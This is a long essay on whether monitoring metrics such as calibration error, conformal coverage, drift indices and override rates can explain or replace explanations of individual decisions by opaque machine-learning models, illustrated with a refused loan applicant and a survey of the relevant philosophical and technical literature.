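# Whether operational monitoring metrics can count as explanations of opaque AI models

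## What monitoring measures and what an explanation supplies

Organisations that use a machine-learning model usually monitor it in operation. They log how long it takes to respond, how often its predictions are correct, whether incoming data still resemble the data they tested it on, and how often staff override its output. Operational monitoring metrics are numbers like these, computed from a running system's inputs, outputs, outcomes or infrastructure. Many of the monitored models are opaque, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot tell why a given input led to a given output. Banks, hospitals and public agencies use such models in decisions about individuals, who may want reasons for those decisions and in some settings have a legal right to them.

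Suppose a lender uses a model to estimate each applicant's probability of default and refuses anyone above 15 percent. It refuses an applicant whose estimate is 22 percent, and she asks why. The loan officer checks the monitoring dashboard and finds every figure within its limits. Uptime for the month was 99.97 percent, calibration error is 0.02, the drift index is 0.04, and staff overrode 3 percent of the model's recommendations. The dashboard would look the same whether her estimate came from her debts, a change of job in the spring, or a blank field that the software read as a zero.

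In *TRACE*, Pathak (2026), a practitioner, describes a fraud-detection network at a financial firm that handled 50,000 transactions a day with 98.46 percent accuracy. The monitoring dashboards showed no problems when auditors picked out one denied transaction and asked for an explanation that met banking rules. The team had two common explanation tools but could not produce such an explanation, and the same was true of 23 percent of the system's decisions. Pathak does not name the firm, so the story rests on the author's word. *TRACE* proposes another metric, the share of decisions for which no available explanation reaches a quality threshold. The quality score combines how much of a prediction the leading inputs account for, how far the two tools agree, and how stable their output stays over time. This metric may be worth tracking, but it would not tell a customer why her transaction was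 denied. The two tools can also agree and both be wrong about the model.

People who discuss cases like these tend to run three claims together:

- Monitoring metrics are explanations of the model.
- Good metrics make explanations unnecessary.
- Metrics are one kind of evidence about a system, and explanations are another kind that stands beside them.

A person can believe that a calibration error of 0.02 explains nothing and still think a lender owes its customers only a well-calibrated model. Treating metrics and explanations as separate kinds of evidence also doesn't settle how much of each a given decision needs.

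Some of the confusion between monitoring metrics and explanations comes from how they are classified. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems from the Point of View of AI Ethics* (Kemell, Nurminen and Vakkuri, 2024) sorts monitoring metrics into seven categories (data, model, infrastructure, process, business, user and domain-specific) and lists feature importance and counterfactual explanations under model metrics, along with accuracy. *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2020) treats explaining predictions as a separate task from tracking performance, incoming data and drift. Neither paper sets out to argue about what an explanation is, but a manager who sees "explainability" as one entry on a dashboard can easily mistake the whole dashboard for an explanation.

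### Four families of metrics

For the lender's purposes, the figures fall into four groups. The table leaves out process and business metrics, such as how often engineers release a new version or how much the system earns, because they are mostly about the organisation.

| Family | Typical figures | What the lender can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Uptime, latency, server load, failed requests | Is the service running and replying in time? |
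| Predictive performance | Accuracy, precision, recall, calibration error, conformal coverage | How often do outputs match outcomes, and does the stated confidence fit? |
| Data drift | Population stability index and other measures of distance between datasets | Do today's applicants resemble those on whom the lender checked the model? |
| Human override and complaint rates | Share of recommendations that staff reverse, complaints per thousand decisions | How often do people who deal with the output reject it? |

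Infrastructure metrics such as latency and memory use come from ordinary software engineering and barely depend on what the model computes. If the lender replaced its model with random decisions, latency would probably fall. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a review of 44 studies, that a model's performance can decline when the data change while processor and memory use stay normal.

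Performance figures compare a model's outputs with what happened. Accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, misleads when one outcome is rare. The fraud model profiled in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) scores about 4.2 million transactions a day, of which about 0.08 percent are fraudulent, so a model that never flagged anything would be right 99.92 percent of the time. Engineers therefore look at precision, the share of flagged cases that really are fraud (0.71 here), and recall, the share of fraud that the model flags (0.83). At those rates, the model catches about 2,790 of some 3,360 frauds a day and also flags about 1,140 honest transactions. Even when the system performs as profiled, the customers affected could fairly ask why their transactions were flagged.

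All of this depends on learning the true outcome. Klaise and colleagues note that in many applications true outcomes arrive late, cost a lot to collect or are unreliable. A lender also never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right. If a model attaches 90 percent confidence to each of a thousand predictions, about 900 of them should prove correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. An analyst sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence (usually 15, according to *Beyond ECE* (2026)), takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

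$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ the share of them that were right, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ their mean confidence.

Suppose the lender has 400 finished loans in two bins. In a bin of 100 loans, the model's average confidence in repayment was 88 percent, and 82 percent of the borrowers repaid, a gap of 0.06. In the other bin, of 300 loans, average confidence was 96 percent and 97 percent repaid, a gap of 0.01. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the loans gives an error of 0.25 × 0.06 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0225, which appears on the dashboard as 0.02. This low figure hides the model's overconfidence about the 100 borrowers in the first bin. The formula also drops the sign of each gap, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*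 (2024) points out, so it treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds that the result can change with the number of bins, and that the formula uses averages within bins rather than individual predictions.

The model estimated a 22 percent chance that the refused applicant would default, which means 78 percent confidence that she would repay. The lender makes loans at that level only by override, so the 400 loans behind the calibration figure may include none like the one she applied for.

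With conformal coverage, the lender sets the error rate in advance and the predictions widen to meet it. The method returns a set of outcomes instead of a single answer, which can contain "will repay", "will default", or both. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives an algorithm for the split version, in which the lender holds back some past cases and scores each one by how badly the true outcome fits the model's prediction. With 99 held-back cases and a target of 90 percent coverage, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. A new applicant's set contains every outcome whose score is at or below that threshold.

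This works if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling their order would leave the joint probabilities unchanged. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90 percent probability of being among the lowest 90. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives this proof in a few lines, and *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) concludes that the guarantee does not depend on the model being correct. A bad model needs larger sets to reach the same coverage, and a lender could reach any target by answering "repay or default" for everyone.

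Coverage is also an average. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) distinguishes this marginal guarantee from the stronger conditional one, which must hold for each kind of input. A system can cover 95 percent of cases among four-fifths of applicants and 70 percent among the remaining fifth, and still have 90 percent coverage overall. An applicant cannot tell from the overall figure which group she is in.

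Drift metrics are useful partly because they need no outcomes. In credit scoring the standard one is the population stability index. The lender divides applicants into $k$ categories and compares each category's current share $P_j$ with its share $q_j$ in the reference data:

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}(P_j-q_j)\,\ln\frac{P_j}{q_j}$$

If tenants and homeowners each made up half of the reference population and the split is now 60/40, the index is 0.10 × ln 1.2 + (−0.10) × ln 0.8, or about 0.04. A rule of thumb reported in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) treats values below 0.1 as no substantial change and values of 0.25 or more as substantial. The index would reach 0.1 at a split of roughly 66/34 and 0.25 at roughly 74/26. The same review cites work by Yurdakul and Naranjo, who prefer critical values taken from the index's statistical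 distribution. Their objection is a strong one because fixed thresholds ignore sample size. A 60/40 split gives an index of about 0.04 whether there are fifty applicants, where the shift could easily be chance, or 100,000, where it could not.

A one-variable index also misses changes in how variables relate to each other, a drawback that Klaise and colleagues consider fundamental. If tenants went from mostly young to mostly old while the overall shares of tenants and of young people stayed the same, both indices would be zero. More importantly here, an index computed on inputs such as housing or income does not involve the model, so any two models that receive the same applicants get the same drift figure, whatever they do with the data.

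Loan officers sometimes use their own judgement to override a credit-scoring model. *Model Management Best Practices*, a guide from the credit-scoring company FICO, distinguishes high-side overrides, in which the lender declines someone who scored above the cut-off, from low-side overrides, in which it accepts someone who scored below. On such scales a higher score means a safer borrower. In a 1997 bulletin the OCC, the US regulator of national banks, listed excessive overrides among the problems its examiners had found in credit scoring. But a high override rate is hard to interpret on its own, because loan officers may know things that the model lacks or may be acting on prejudice. A low rate could mean that the model is excellent or that staff have stopped checking it. FICO sensibly recommends a reason code for every override, but these codes record the loan officer's reasons for departing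 from the model. Complaint rates can miss problems because people who never learn why a lender refused them may not know that they have anything to complain about.

### Dependability

A healthy dashboard is supposed to support dependability, which Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) define in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". Dependability has five attributes: availability (readiness for correct service), reliability (continuity of correct service), safety (no catastrophic consequences for users or the environment), integrity (no improper alterations) and maintainability (the capacity to undergo repair and change). Their second definition, meant as a test, is that a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Most monitoring metrics are ways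 of counting, so they fit this second definition.

A count alone cannot satisfy the word "justifiably" in the first definition. In the same vocabulary, a fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is wrong service at the point where users receive it. A fault that has not yet caused an error is dormant. In the credit application example, if the software reads a blank "years at address" field as zero, that is a fault, which lies dormant until someone leaves the field empty. The false zero is then an error. If it pushes the estimate above 15 percent, the wrongful refusal is a failure, and the lender will count it only if somebody recognises it as one.

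Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone cannot justify very high levels of confidence, so engineers of critical systems have also required a thorough understanding of a system's internal design. They consider this understanding infeasible for machine learning at present, and propose surrounding models with simpler, better-understood components that check them. Engineers in the tradition that the term "dependability" comes from have therefore never accepted a good record as sufficient justification where the stakes are highest. They require less for everyday risks, and a lender's system may well qualify as dependable even if nobody can explain any of its refusals.

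### Opacity

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, uses a rejected credit-card application to distinguish kinds of opacity. In what Müller calls shallow opacity, the bank could find out why the system rejected the customer but does not tell her. This is secrecy, and disclosure would remove it. In standard "black box" opacity, the experts do not know the reason either. Deep opacity, the extreme case, is opacity that no expert could remove even with the best efforts.

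Lack of expertise is a separate problem. The applicant could not read the model's code, and her loan officer probably could not either, but if a statistician at the lender can say why the estimate came out at 22 percent, the lender only needs to ask. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) lists concealment, technical illiteracy and size or complexity as reasons why a system can be opaque. When asking whether metrics can replace explanations, it helps to use "opaque" more strictly, only for cases where competent people with full access still cannot tell why a particular input produced a particular output.

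Size is the hardest of these to separate out. Hatherley and colleagues trace this sort of opacity to models with more parameters than human short-term memory can hold. That seems partly right, but a lookup table with a million rows is not opaque, since anyone can find the applicant's row. The fraud model mentioned earlier consists of 250 decision trees, each at most six levels deep, so a single score takes no more than 1,500 yes-or-no comparisons. An auditor could print them all and still struggle to say what mattered, because the same few variables can appear in hundreds of comparisons whose contributions add up and cancel out. The difficulty comes from how the parts combine, and size adds to it only by giving them more opportunities to do so.

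Hatherley and colleagues also cite Anders Søgaard's distinction between training opacity, where experts cannot say how the training data led to the model's parameters, and inference opacity, where they cannot say why the model gives a certain output for a certain input. The refused applicant faces inference opacity, so she does not need to know how the model was trained.

### Contrastive and counterfactual explanation

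The kind of explanation that matters to her is contrastive. It gives the reason the model produced this output rather than another, and it supports claims about what would have changed the output. She might ask why the lender refused her rather than approved her, or why the model put her at 22 percent when it put a colleague on the same salary at 5. The answer to one may be her debts and to the other her short time in the job. Someone who only asks "why?" usually has one such contrast in mind, and a good answer depends on finding out which.

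Klaise and colleagues describe a counterfactual explanation as the minimal change to the original case that flips the prediction while keeping the case plausible for its class. Suppose the lender's analyst reruns the application with debts at 36 percent of income instead of 45, changes nothing else, and gets an estimate of 14 percent. She can then tell the applicant that the lender would have approved her with debts at that level. This explanation is specific, and anyone with access to the model can check it. It may not be the only true one, since two more years in the same job might also have led to approval.

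Part of the reason for the refusal lies outside the model. Banks choose cut-off scores to suit their own appetite for risk, according to the FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), a handbook for US bank examiners. With a cut-off of 25 percent, this lender would have approved the same applicant on the same estimate. An explanation that mentions only her debts leaves out the cut-off that people at the bank chose.

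An explanation also does not show that the lender was right. Müller holds that people who ask "why?" about a rejected application want reasons that justify the decision as well as an account of what caused it. If the estimate depended on her postcode, the explanation would be complete, but the refusal might still be indefensible. Performance figures can also contribute to a justification. Hatherley and colleagues accept that information about a system's reliability can help doctors justify following or overriding its output, even when they cannot see how the system reached it. People probably confuse metrics with explanations because either can be a reason to accept a decision.

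### Behavioural and structural evidence

Metrics and explanations also rest on different evidence. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish a system's behaviour, which is what it does, from its structure, which enables that behaviour. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, apply this distinction to AI models. An analyst can compute accuracy, calibration error and conformal coverage using only a record of sampled inputs, true labels and the model's outputs. This record is behavioural evidence. Structural evidence concerns how the output depends on the inputs and the model's internal parts, and an analyst has to read the model or intervene on it to get this evidence.

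In the lender's files, applicants with heavy debts also tend to have short job histories, and the lender refuses both groups more often than others. An analyst cannot tell from the files alone whether the model responds to debt, job history or a combination of the two. So she copies the refused application, changes only the debt, and runs it through the model again. This intervention gives her structural evidence, even though she has not looked inside the model.

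Explanation tools can therefore fall on either side of the line, depending on how they work. Hatherley and colleagues describe post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces for a finished model, as reconstructions from the model's prior record of inputs and outputs. Klaise and colleagues describe black-box explainers that repeatedly query the model with modified inputs. In the lender's case, a tool that works only from stored decisions has to assume how the influence divides between debt and job history, because the two moved together in those decisions. New queries can vary one without the other, but they also describe applicants of a kind the model has rarely or never processed, such as people with very large debts and thirty years in the same job. Its outputs for these cases may be a poor guide to how it treats real applicants.

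## Arguments over whether metrics explain, or make explanation unnecessary

The claim that monitoring metrics are explanations runs into trouble as soon as someone asks about a single decision. For the refused applicant, and a figure such as the calibration error of 0.02, the argument against it goes as follows:

1. An explanation of her refusal must identify what the model's output depended on, well enough to support claims about what would have changed it.
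2. A monitoring metric summarises many outputs, or the inputs and running conditions that went with them.
3. Models that depend on their inputs in different ways can produce the same value of the metric.
4. Someone who knows only that value therefore cannot tell what this output depended on.
5. So the metric does not explain her refusal.

Most disagreement is likely to concern premise 1, because in everyday speech any clarifying information can count as an explanation. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, acknowledge this looser use and set it aside. For decisions, they want an account of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion, and it should answer at least one of three questions:

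- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one?

The calibration error is not an answer to any of these questions. The lender computed it from finished loans, so it would be the same if the applicant's debts had been half as large. It is therefore not an explanation under the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation, in which explaining an outcome means showing how it would have differed if someone had intervened to change one of its causes. Nor is it an answer to the contrastive question, because the same number covers both her and the colleague at 5 percent and so cannot explain the difference between them.

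Only premise 3 needs a proof, and one can construct two credit models that rely on different inputs but match on every performance figure.

Premise 2 is too simple, because monitoring software can also record numbers for single cases, such as the model's confidence or a conformal prediction set. The applicant's set might contain both "will repay" and "will default", meaning that the method could not exclude either outcome at the chosen error rate. This result is specific to her case, but it does not show whether the model responded to her debts or to her short time in the job. Averaging is therefore only part of the problem. Her confidence score is also an output of the model, so she would need an explanation of that too.

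A raw log can explain an estimate better than the metrics computed from it. Suppose the log contains a second applicant whose details match the first applicant's in every field except debt, which is lower, and whose estimate was 14 percent. If the model always returns the same output for the same input, this pair shows how the lower debt would have changed the first applicant's estimate, just as a rerun would. Averaging over the log discards that information. Exact pairs are rare when an application has dozens of fields, so an analyst who wants one usually has to create it by changing a field and rerunning the model.

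### What metrics do explain

The best reply on behalf of metrics is that they explain many other facts. Suppose the lender's model is right about 90 percent of tenants and 96 percent of homeowners, so its overall accuracy is 93 percent when the two groups are equally common. Among the loans that ended last month, three-quarters were to tenants, so accuracy fell to 91.5 percent even though the model did no worse with either group. The population stability index for housing, which measures how much the mix of tenants and homeowners changed, was 0.27 on these loans.

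These figures explain the fall in accuracy by the standard that the calibration error failed, because accuracy would have stayed at 93 percent with the old mix of tenants and homeowners. The index alone would not have explained the fall. Accuracy can also fall when a recession changes who repays, and the analyst needs the breakdown by group to rule that out. If the lender set an alarm to go off whenever the index exceeds 0.25, the value of 0.27 fully explains why it went off.

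Infrastructure records can occasionally help explain a single refusal. If a request to the credit bureau timed out and the software filled the debt field with a default value, the log entry for that request is the start of an explanation, and rerunning the model with the applicant's true debts would complete it. The month's uptime of 99.97 percent would still not help explain her refusal. The numbered argument therefore applies only to explanations of particular outputs of the model, and a manager can still use metrics to explain the performance of the service.

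*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by several dozen researchers, comes close to claiming that a record of good performance is itself a kind of transparency. It proposes moving from the black box to a "behavioral box", where transparency comes "through consistently observable and verifiable outputs". It seems fairer to read this as an argument that people can often do without explanations than as a literal claim that any well-tested model is transparent. The paper's own glossary defines a transparent model as one whose internal logic is fully visible, and accuracy as a statistic that takes no account of how or why the model makes its predictions. The literal claim is more likely to enter unnoticed through paperwork, for example if a company answers a request for reasons with a validation report.

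### Reliability in place of explanation

The claim that good metrics make explanations unnecessary has better arguments behind it. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) summarises several before criticising them. Alex John London argued in 2019 that when doctors do not understand the causes of a disease, preferring explainable systems to more accurate ones can harm patients, because some go undiagnosed and others have unnecessary tests. Doctors often cannot explain why a treatment works either, so London sees no reason to hold AI systems to a higher standard.

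Afroogh and colleagues give the example of acetaminophen (paracetamol), which people have used safely for decades although its mechanism is still not fully understood. The example supports monitoring less than it seems to. In a controlled trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not others, which supports claims about what would have happened without it. A lender's performance record contains no such comparison. A doctor who prescribes the drug can also say what it is for and why this patient needs it, even if nobody can fully describe the chemistry.

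London's argument also depends on accuracy benefiting the person the decision is about. A patient and her doctor both want the right diagnosis. When a lender's model becomes more accurate, most of the benefit goes to the lender, although better predictions would also spare some people loans they could not repay. A refused applicant could accept everything London says about medicine and still want to know why the lender refused her.

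The most developed version of the view is computational reliabilism, which Juan Durán has defended with Nico Formanek and with Karin Jongsma. It holds that researchers are justified in believing an AI system's results if the process that produces them usually gives trustworthy results. Durán and Jongsma write that this solves the problem of opacity in an unusual way, since "it makes no attempts to solve it".

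But reliabilism requires more than a dashboard provides. Buijsman points out that Durán counts algorithmic metrics as only one indicator of reliability, alongside formal methods, expert competence and the standards of a research culture. Buijsman's example is a system that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a technical accuracy test, but it would fail Durán's standard because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable indicator of criminality. An expert applying the same check to the lender's model would need to know which inputs affect its estimates. A list of the inputs would reveal an absurd one, such as a photograph, but it wouldn't show whether the model was using an acceptable input in an absurd way.

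Reliabilists do have good examples in science. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) discusses the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes that produced the first image of a black hole's shadow. Its data are so sparse that many different images fit them. Analysis is also slow (an image published in 2024 used observations from 2018), and machine learning could speed it up. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can trust an opaque imaging method without explanations, but only where other methods provide independent checks on its results.

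This condition is sensible, but a lender meets it only in part. The lender can check its estimates independently against repayment for people who received loans. It has no such check for refusals unless it approves a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and sees how many repay. Few lenders would want to pay for that on a large scale. Reliability is therefore hardest to demonstrate for refusals, which are the decisions people are most likely to question.

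Some people want explanations mainly to catch discrimination. Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that they don't need them for this, because the distribution of outcomes is enough to reveal bias and engineers have ways to correct it in opaque models. She is at least partly right. Doshi-Velez and colleagues agree that some subtle errors and some discrimination may show up only in aggregate. For example, an analyst who controls for other factors might find that a system approves more loans for men than for women. Explaining one refusal would not reveal that pattern, but the analyst could not tell from the pattern alone whether a particular woman would have got the loan if she had been a man.

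### Proposals to put validation first

The case for reliability has also become a policy proposal. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) want regulators to make validation central, by which they mean checking that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. They consider this cheaper and more practical than explaining complex models. They classify systems by validity and explainability, and focus mostly on those that are valid but opaque. For these they recommend testing before and after deployment, independent auditors, and liability rules that make developers pay for failures.

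Their position is milder than it first appears. They say that validation "must not become a justification for perpetuating opacity" and that developers should invest in explanations where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant. One of their examples shows why explanations matter. A credit-scoring system trained on incomplete or biased data may penalise certain groups, and without explanations, they write, the people affected cannot identify or challenge the source of the bias. They use the example to illustrate systems that are both opaque and invalid. But a lender may not know that its system is invalid until somebody has found the fault, so the example also counts against relying on validation alone.

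Afroogh and colleagues go further, arguing that attempts to explain black boxes are paradoxical. Many explanation tools build a second, simpler model to imitate the original. If the second model matches the original completely, they argue, the original was interpretable all along and nobody needed the copy. If it doesn't, people need a third model to explain how the first two are related, then perhaps a fourth, and so on. Expert review would not help, in their view, because experts would only endorse an inaccurate account.

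The paradox depends on treating an incomplete explanation as a false one. The formal definition groups together all second models that are not both complete and faithful. But a statement such as "with debts at 36 percent of income, the estimate would have been 14 percent" can be true even though it leaves out most of what the model computes. The analyst can check it by rerunning the application with that debt figure, without a third model. The criticism is much stronger against an imitation model that nobody has checked near the decision in question. It is also aimed at explanations produced afterwards for end users, and its proponents still want developers to study how models work internally.

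One proposal is to replace explanations with verification. Experts in the relevant field would test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, and other people would rely on the experts, as patients rely on a doctor's prescription. This suits outputs that an expert can check independently, as a radiologist can by looking at the scan herself. But when a system estimates that a loan applicant has a 22 percent risk of default, the loan officer cannot check the outcome because it hasn't happened yet. She can ask whether the estimate rests on correct data and sensible considerations, but to find out she needs some account of what it depended on.

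They also hold that a system that was always right would need no explanations in practice. This is doubtful even as an idealisation. If a lender's model correctly predicted who would default, an applicant who was refused would have no error to complain about, but she might still want to know what she could change to get a different answer next year.

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) object specifically to using an understanding of a model's internal mechanism as the deciding test for whether it may be deployed. They give two main reasons. First, capability varies between similar tasks, so permission should attach to a particular use. In one field experiment, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on a task beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. Second, societies have long relied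 on experts whose minds nobody can inspect. A hospital doesn't need a theory of a surgeon's cognition because it has examinations, supervised practice, records of outcomes, malpractice liability and a procedure for withdrawing her licence.

They add that understanding a mechanism does not guarantee control over it. In one clinical study they cite, a model's internal representations contained information about hazards 53 percentage points more often than its output reflected it.

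Their alternative has six requirements. A deployment needs a defined domain, outputs that someone can check, monitoring after release, a named party who is accountable, a way for affected people to contest decisions, and a procedure for withdrawing the system. For a deployment $d$, each requirement $v_i(d)$ scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented and 0 if not, and the result is the lowest score:

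$$\mathrm{VC}_{\min}(d)=\min_i v_i(d)$$

If the lender met every requirement except contestability, its average would be 0.83 but its result would be 0, and it should not get permission to use the model. Better calibration or uptime would not change that result.

Contestability here means that people can obtain reasons and appeal. The proposal that seems most opposed to explanations therefore requires them for decisions like the applicant's. Konrad and colleagues would apparently accept the explanation based on her debts, since they cite counterfactual explanations as evidence that people can contest the decisions of opaque models. They reject the demand to open the model first.

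One weakness of the scoring is its suggested rough measure of contestability, a documented appeal process with recorded response times and outcomes. A lender could promptly send every refused applicant a letter giving the wrong reason and still score 1. Contestability also requires someone to check that the reasons are true of the model.

### The argument from outcomes

Buijsman rejects the usual assumption among defenders of reliability that a more accurate system leads to better decisions. His objection is effective because he accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter. In high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, so the outcome depends on when she follows or overrides the model.

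The number of correct final decisions can vary widely even when a model's accuracy and override rate stay the same. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases correctly, and staff override 100 of its answers. Its accuracy is 90 percent and its override rate is 10 percent, whichever answers they override. If they override the 100 wrong answers, every final decision is correct. If they override 100 right answers, only 800 are correct. If they choose at random, they will on average correct 10 errors and spoil 90 right answers, which leaves 820 correct.

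Buijsman thinks good explanations would help people tell right outputs from wrong ones. He admits that common explanation methods have so far done little to improve people's decisions, and the experimental evidence is mixed. He replies that people given explanations in these studies were also no better at predicting what the system would do next, so the methods had probably failed to give them any understanding. Predicting a system's next output is a separate test from making good decisions with it, so if people learned to predict a system well and still used it badly, that would count against his interpretation. Without this separate test, a defender of explanations could excuse any failure by saying the explanation wasn't a real one.

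Buijsman's second argument is that accuracy at launch does not reflect how well an organisation can find and fix errors later. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed the cars down, people could guess the cause from the moon's colour and shape. The causes of subtler errors are harder to guess. An explanation might point to the cause, although Buijsman concedes that this may be partly wishful thinking, since engineers often have few ways to fix a model apart from retraining it on different data.

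Buijsman concedes that he sees no outcome-based argument against an opaque system if, after all these difficulties, it still produces better results than an explainable alternative. The argument therefore does not establish that explanations are always necessary. It does mean that figures about the model alone cannot show whether one is needed, and that an organisation that relies on outcomes should measure the final decisions, including how they turn out after appeals and corrections.

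Buijsman proposes moving opaque models away from decisions that need explaining. He describes a health insurer whose system pays high-scoring claims automatically and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI. Every rejection comes from a person who can give reasons for it. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, one radiologist and one AI system examined the images independently, and a flag from either led to further tests. Another system suggests which tests would reduce uncertainty about whether a patient has sepsis, and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor.

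A lender could copy the insurer by letting the model approve safe applications and having loan officers decide the others without seeing the model's estimate. The lender might then need almost nothing but metrics for the automatic approvals. But someone who gets a loan she cannot repay may have grounds for complaint, unlike someone whose insurance claim is paid. An officer who knows that the model declined to approve an application may also be more suspicious of it. Her stated reasons may not be her real ones, since people are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their decisions afterwards, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues note.

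### The need to contest a decision

Other arguments for explanation do not depend on better outcomes. Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy, which includes being able to present one's interests, navigate a system of rules, and hold someone to account for mistakes. Bram Vaassen argues that people need explanations to shape their lives according to their own goals. Seth Lazar argues that people who use AI systems exercise power over others, and that this power is legitimate only if they can explain how they use it. If these philosophers are right, a lender may owe an applicant reasons even if giving them would not change any decision or prevent any default.

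How much explanation a loan applicant needs depends on her complaint. If the lender has the wrong figure for her debts, she needs to see the data it used. If she suspects that the model works badly for people with irregular incomes, the right evidence is a monitoring metric, the error rate for that group. If she accepts all the facts but thinks a student loan should count less heavily than credit-card debt, she is disputing the model's reasoning. To do that, she needs to know that the model treated the two alike and that this affected her result. Buijsman sees no good alternative to explanation when someone raises this kind of objection.

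Even a complaint about inaccurate data may require an explanation. Suppose a lender rejected an applicant after recording her debts as 45 percent of income when they were really 43. The lender should correct the figure, but someone has to rerun the application to find out whether she would have got the loan without the error.

Organisations could get around the problem by publishing a system's goals, performance, biases and record on appeals. Buijsman, who has worked on such a framework himself, accepts that this gives people a basis for objecting to the system as a whole. It doesn't help them much with individual decisions, which can be wrong even when the system is acceptable overall. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer have suggested letting people propose an alternative rule for decisions, which the organisation would test against its own. But if the model is opaque, nobody knows precisely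 where its current rule's cut-offs are, so it would be hard to say how the alternative differs.

A defender of reliability could answer that the lender need only offer a second review by a person. That review would be worth having and might correct some mistakes, but the applicant would go into it without knowing whether to talk about her debts, her job or a missing form.

People are not entitled to an explanation of every decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that society generally expects one when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, when there is some value in knowing whether it was mistaken, and when there is reason to suspect a mistake. An applicant who is refused a loan clearly meets the first two conditions. Monitoring metrics bear on the third, because a poor record gives more reason to suspect a mistake and a good one gives less. But an individual result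 can still look strange when the average is good. If a colleague with the same salary and similar debts got a loan, the applicant has grounds to ask for an explanation, whatever the model's calibration error is.

### Explanation, evidence and guarantees compared

Doshi-Velez and colleagues treat explanation as one of three ways to hold an AI system accountable, alongside theoretical guarantees and empirical evidence about its overall performance. The table shows their comparison and applies it to the lender.

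| Approach | Where it works best | An example they give | What it offers the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical guarantee | People can state both the problem and the solution in fully formal terms | Encryption that rests on a proof | Conformal coverage, which holds on average if new applicants are exchangeable with past ones |
| Empirical evidence | Outcomes are well defined, and society can wait for some failures in order to measure them | Fewer safety incidents with an automatic aircraft landing system than with human pilots | Evidence of how often the estimates are right and whether errors fall on particular groups |
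| Explanation | The objectives are not fully specified, and inputs may be wrong | Payment history as the reason for one loan denial, insufficient income for another | The factor that made the difference in her case |

They call guarantees the gold standard where the problem can be fully formalised, which is rarely possible. One of their examples is a lottery, which is fair because it follows an agreed process, even though nobody can fully explain how the pseudo-random numbers came about. Someone who loses a lottery does not need reasons, because nothing about her was supposed to affect the result. But a credit decision is supposed to depend on facts about the applicant, so proof that the lender followed its procedure does not explain why she was refused.

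Empirical evidence can justify or condemn a whole system, but it "cannot be used to assign blame or innocence surrounding a particular decision", they write. This is the numbered argument's conclusion in legal terms. It matters less under strict liability, where an injured person can recover damages without anyone asking how the decision was made. An accident victim can point to her injury, but the applicant could claim a comparable loss only by showing that the lender should have approved her, which requires knowing why it did not.

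Requiring explanations also has drawbacks. Engineers have to design systems to provide them and store the data from each decision, and it may be impossible to answer a question about a factor that nobody recorded. The requirement could also lead an organisation to reject the most accurate system. Where an unexplained system makes fewer errors overall, they suggest, it might be enough to monitor whether the errors disproportionately affect protected groups and whether they even out for each individual. Errors can't even out for someone who applies for one mortgage, though they may for someone whose spam filter makes thousands of decisions. It is also unclear how often organisations have to choose between accuracy and explainability, since Buijsman cites several empirical studies that found no clear trade-off.

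### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Suppose the lender did everything right and had a reliable model together with a faithful explanation of it. It still might not know why people default. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make this argument about science, where researchers often explain a model in the hope of learning about the thing it predicts. They describe a chain of approximations:

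$$f \xleftarrow{\;\phi\;} h^{*} \xleftarrow{\;E\;} g^{*}$$

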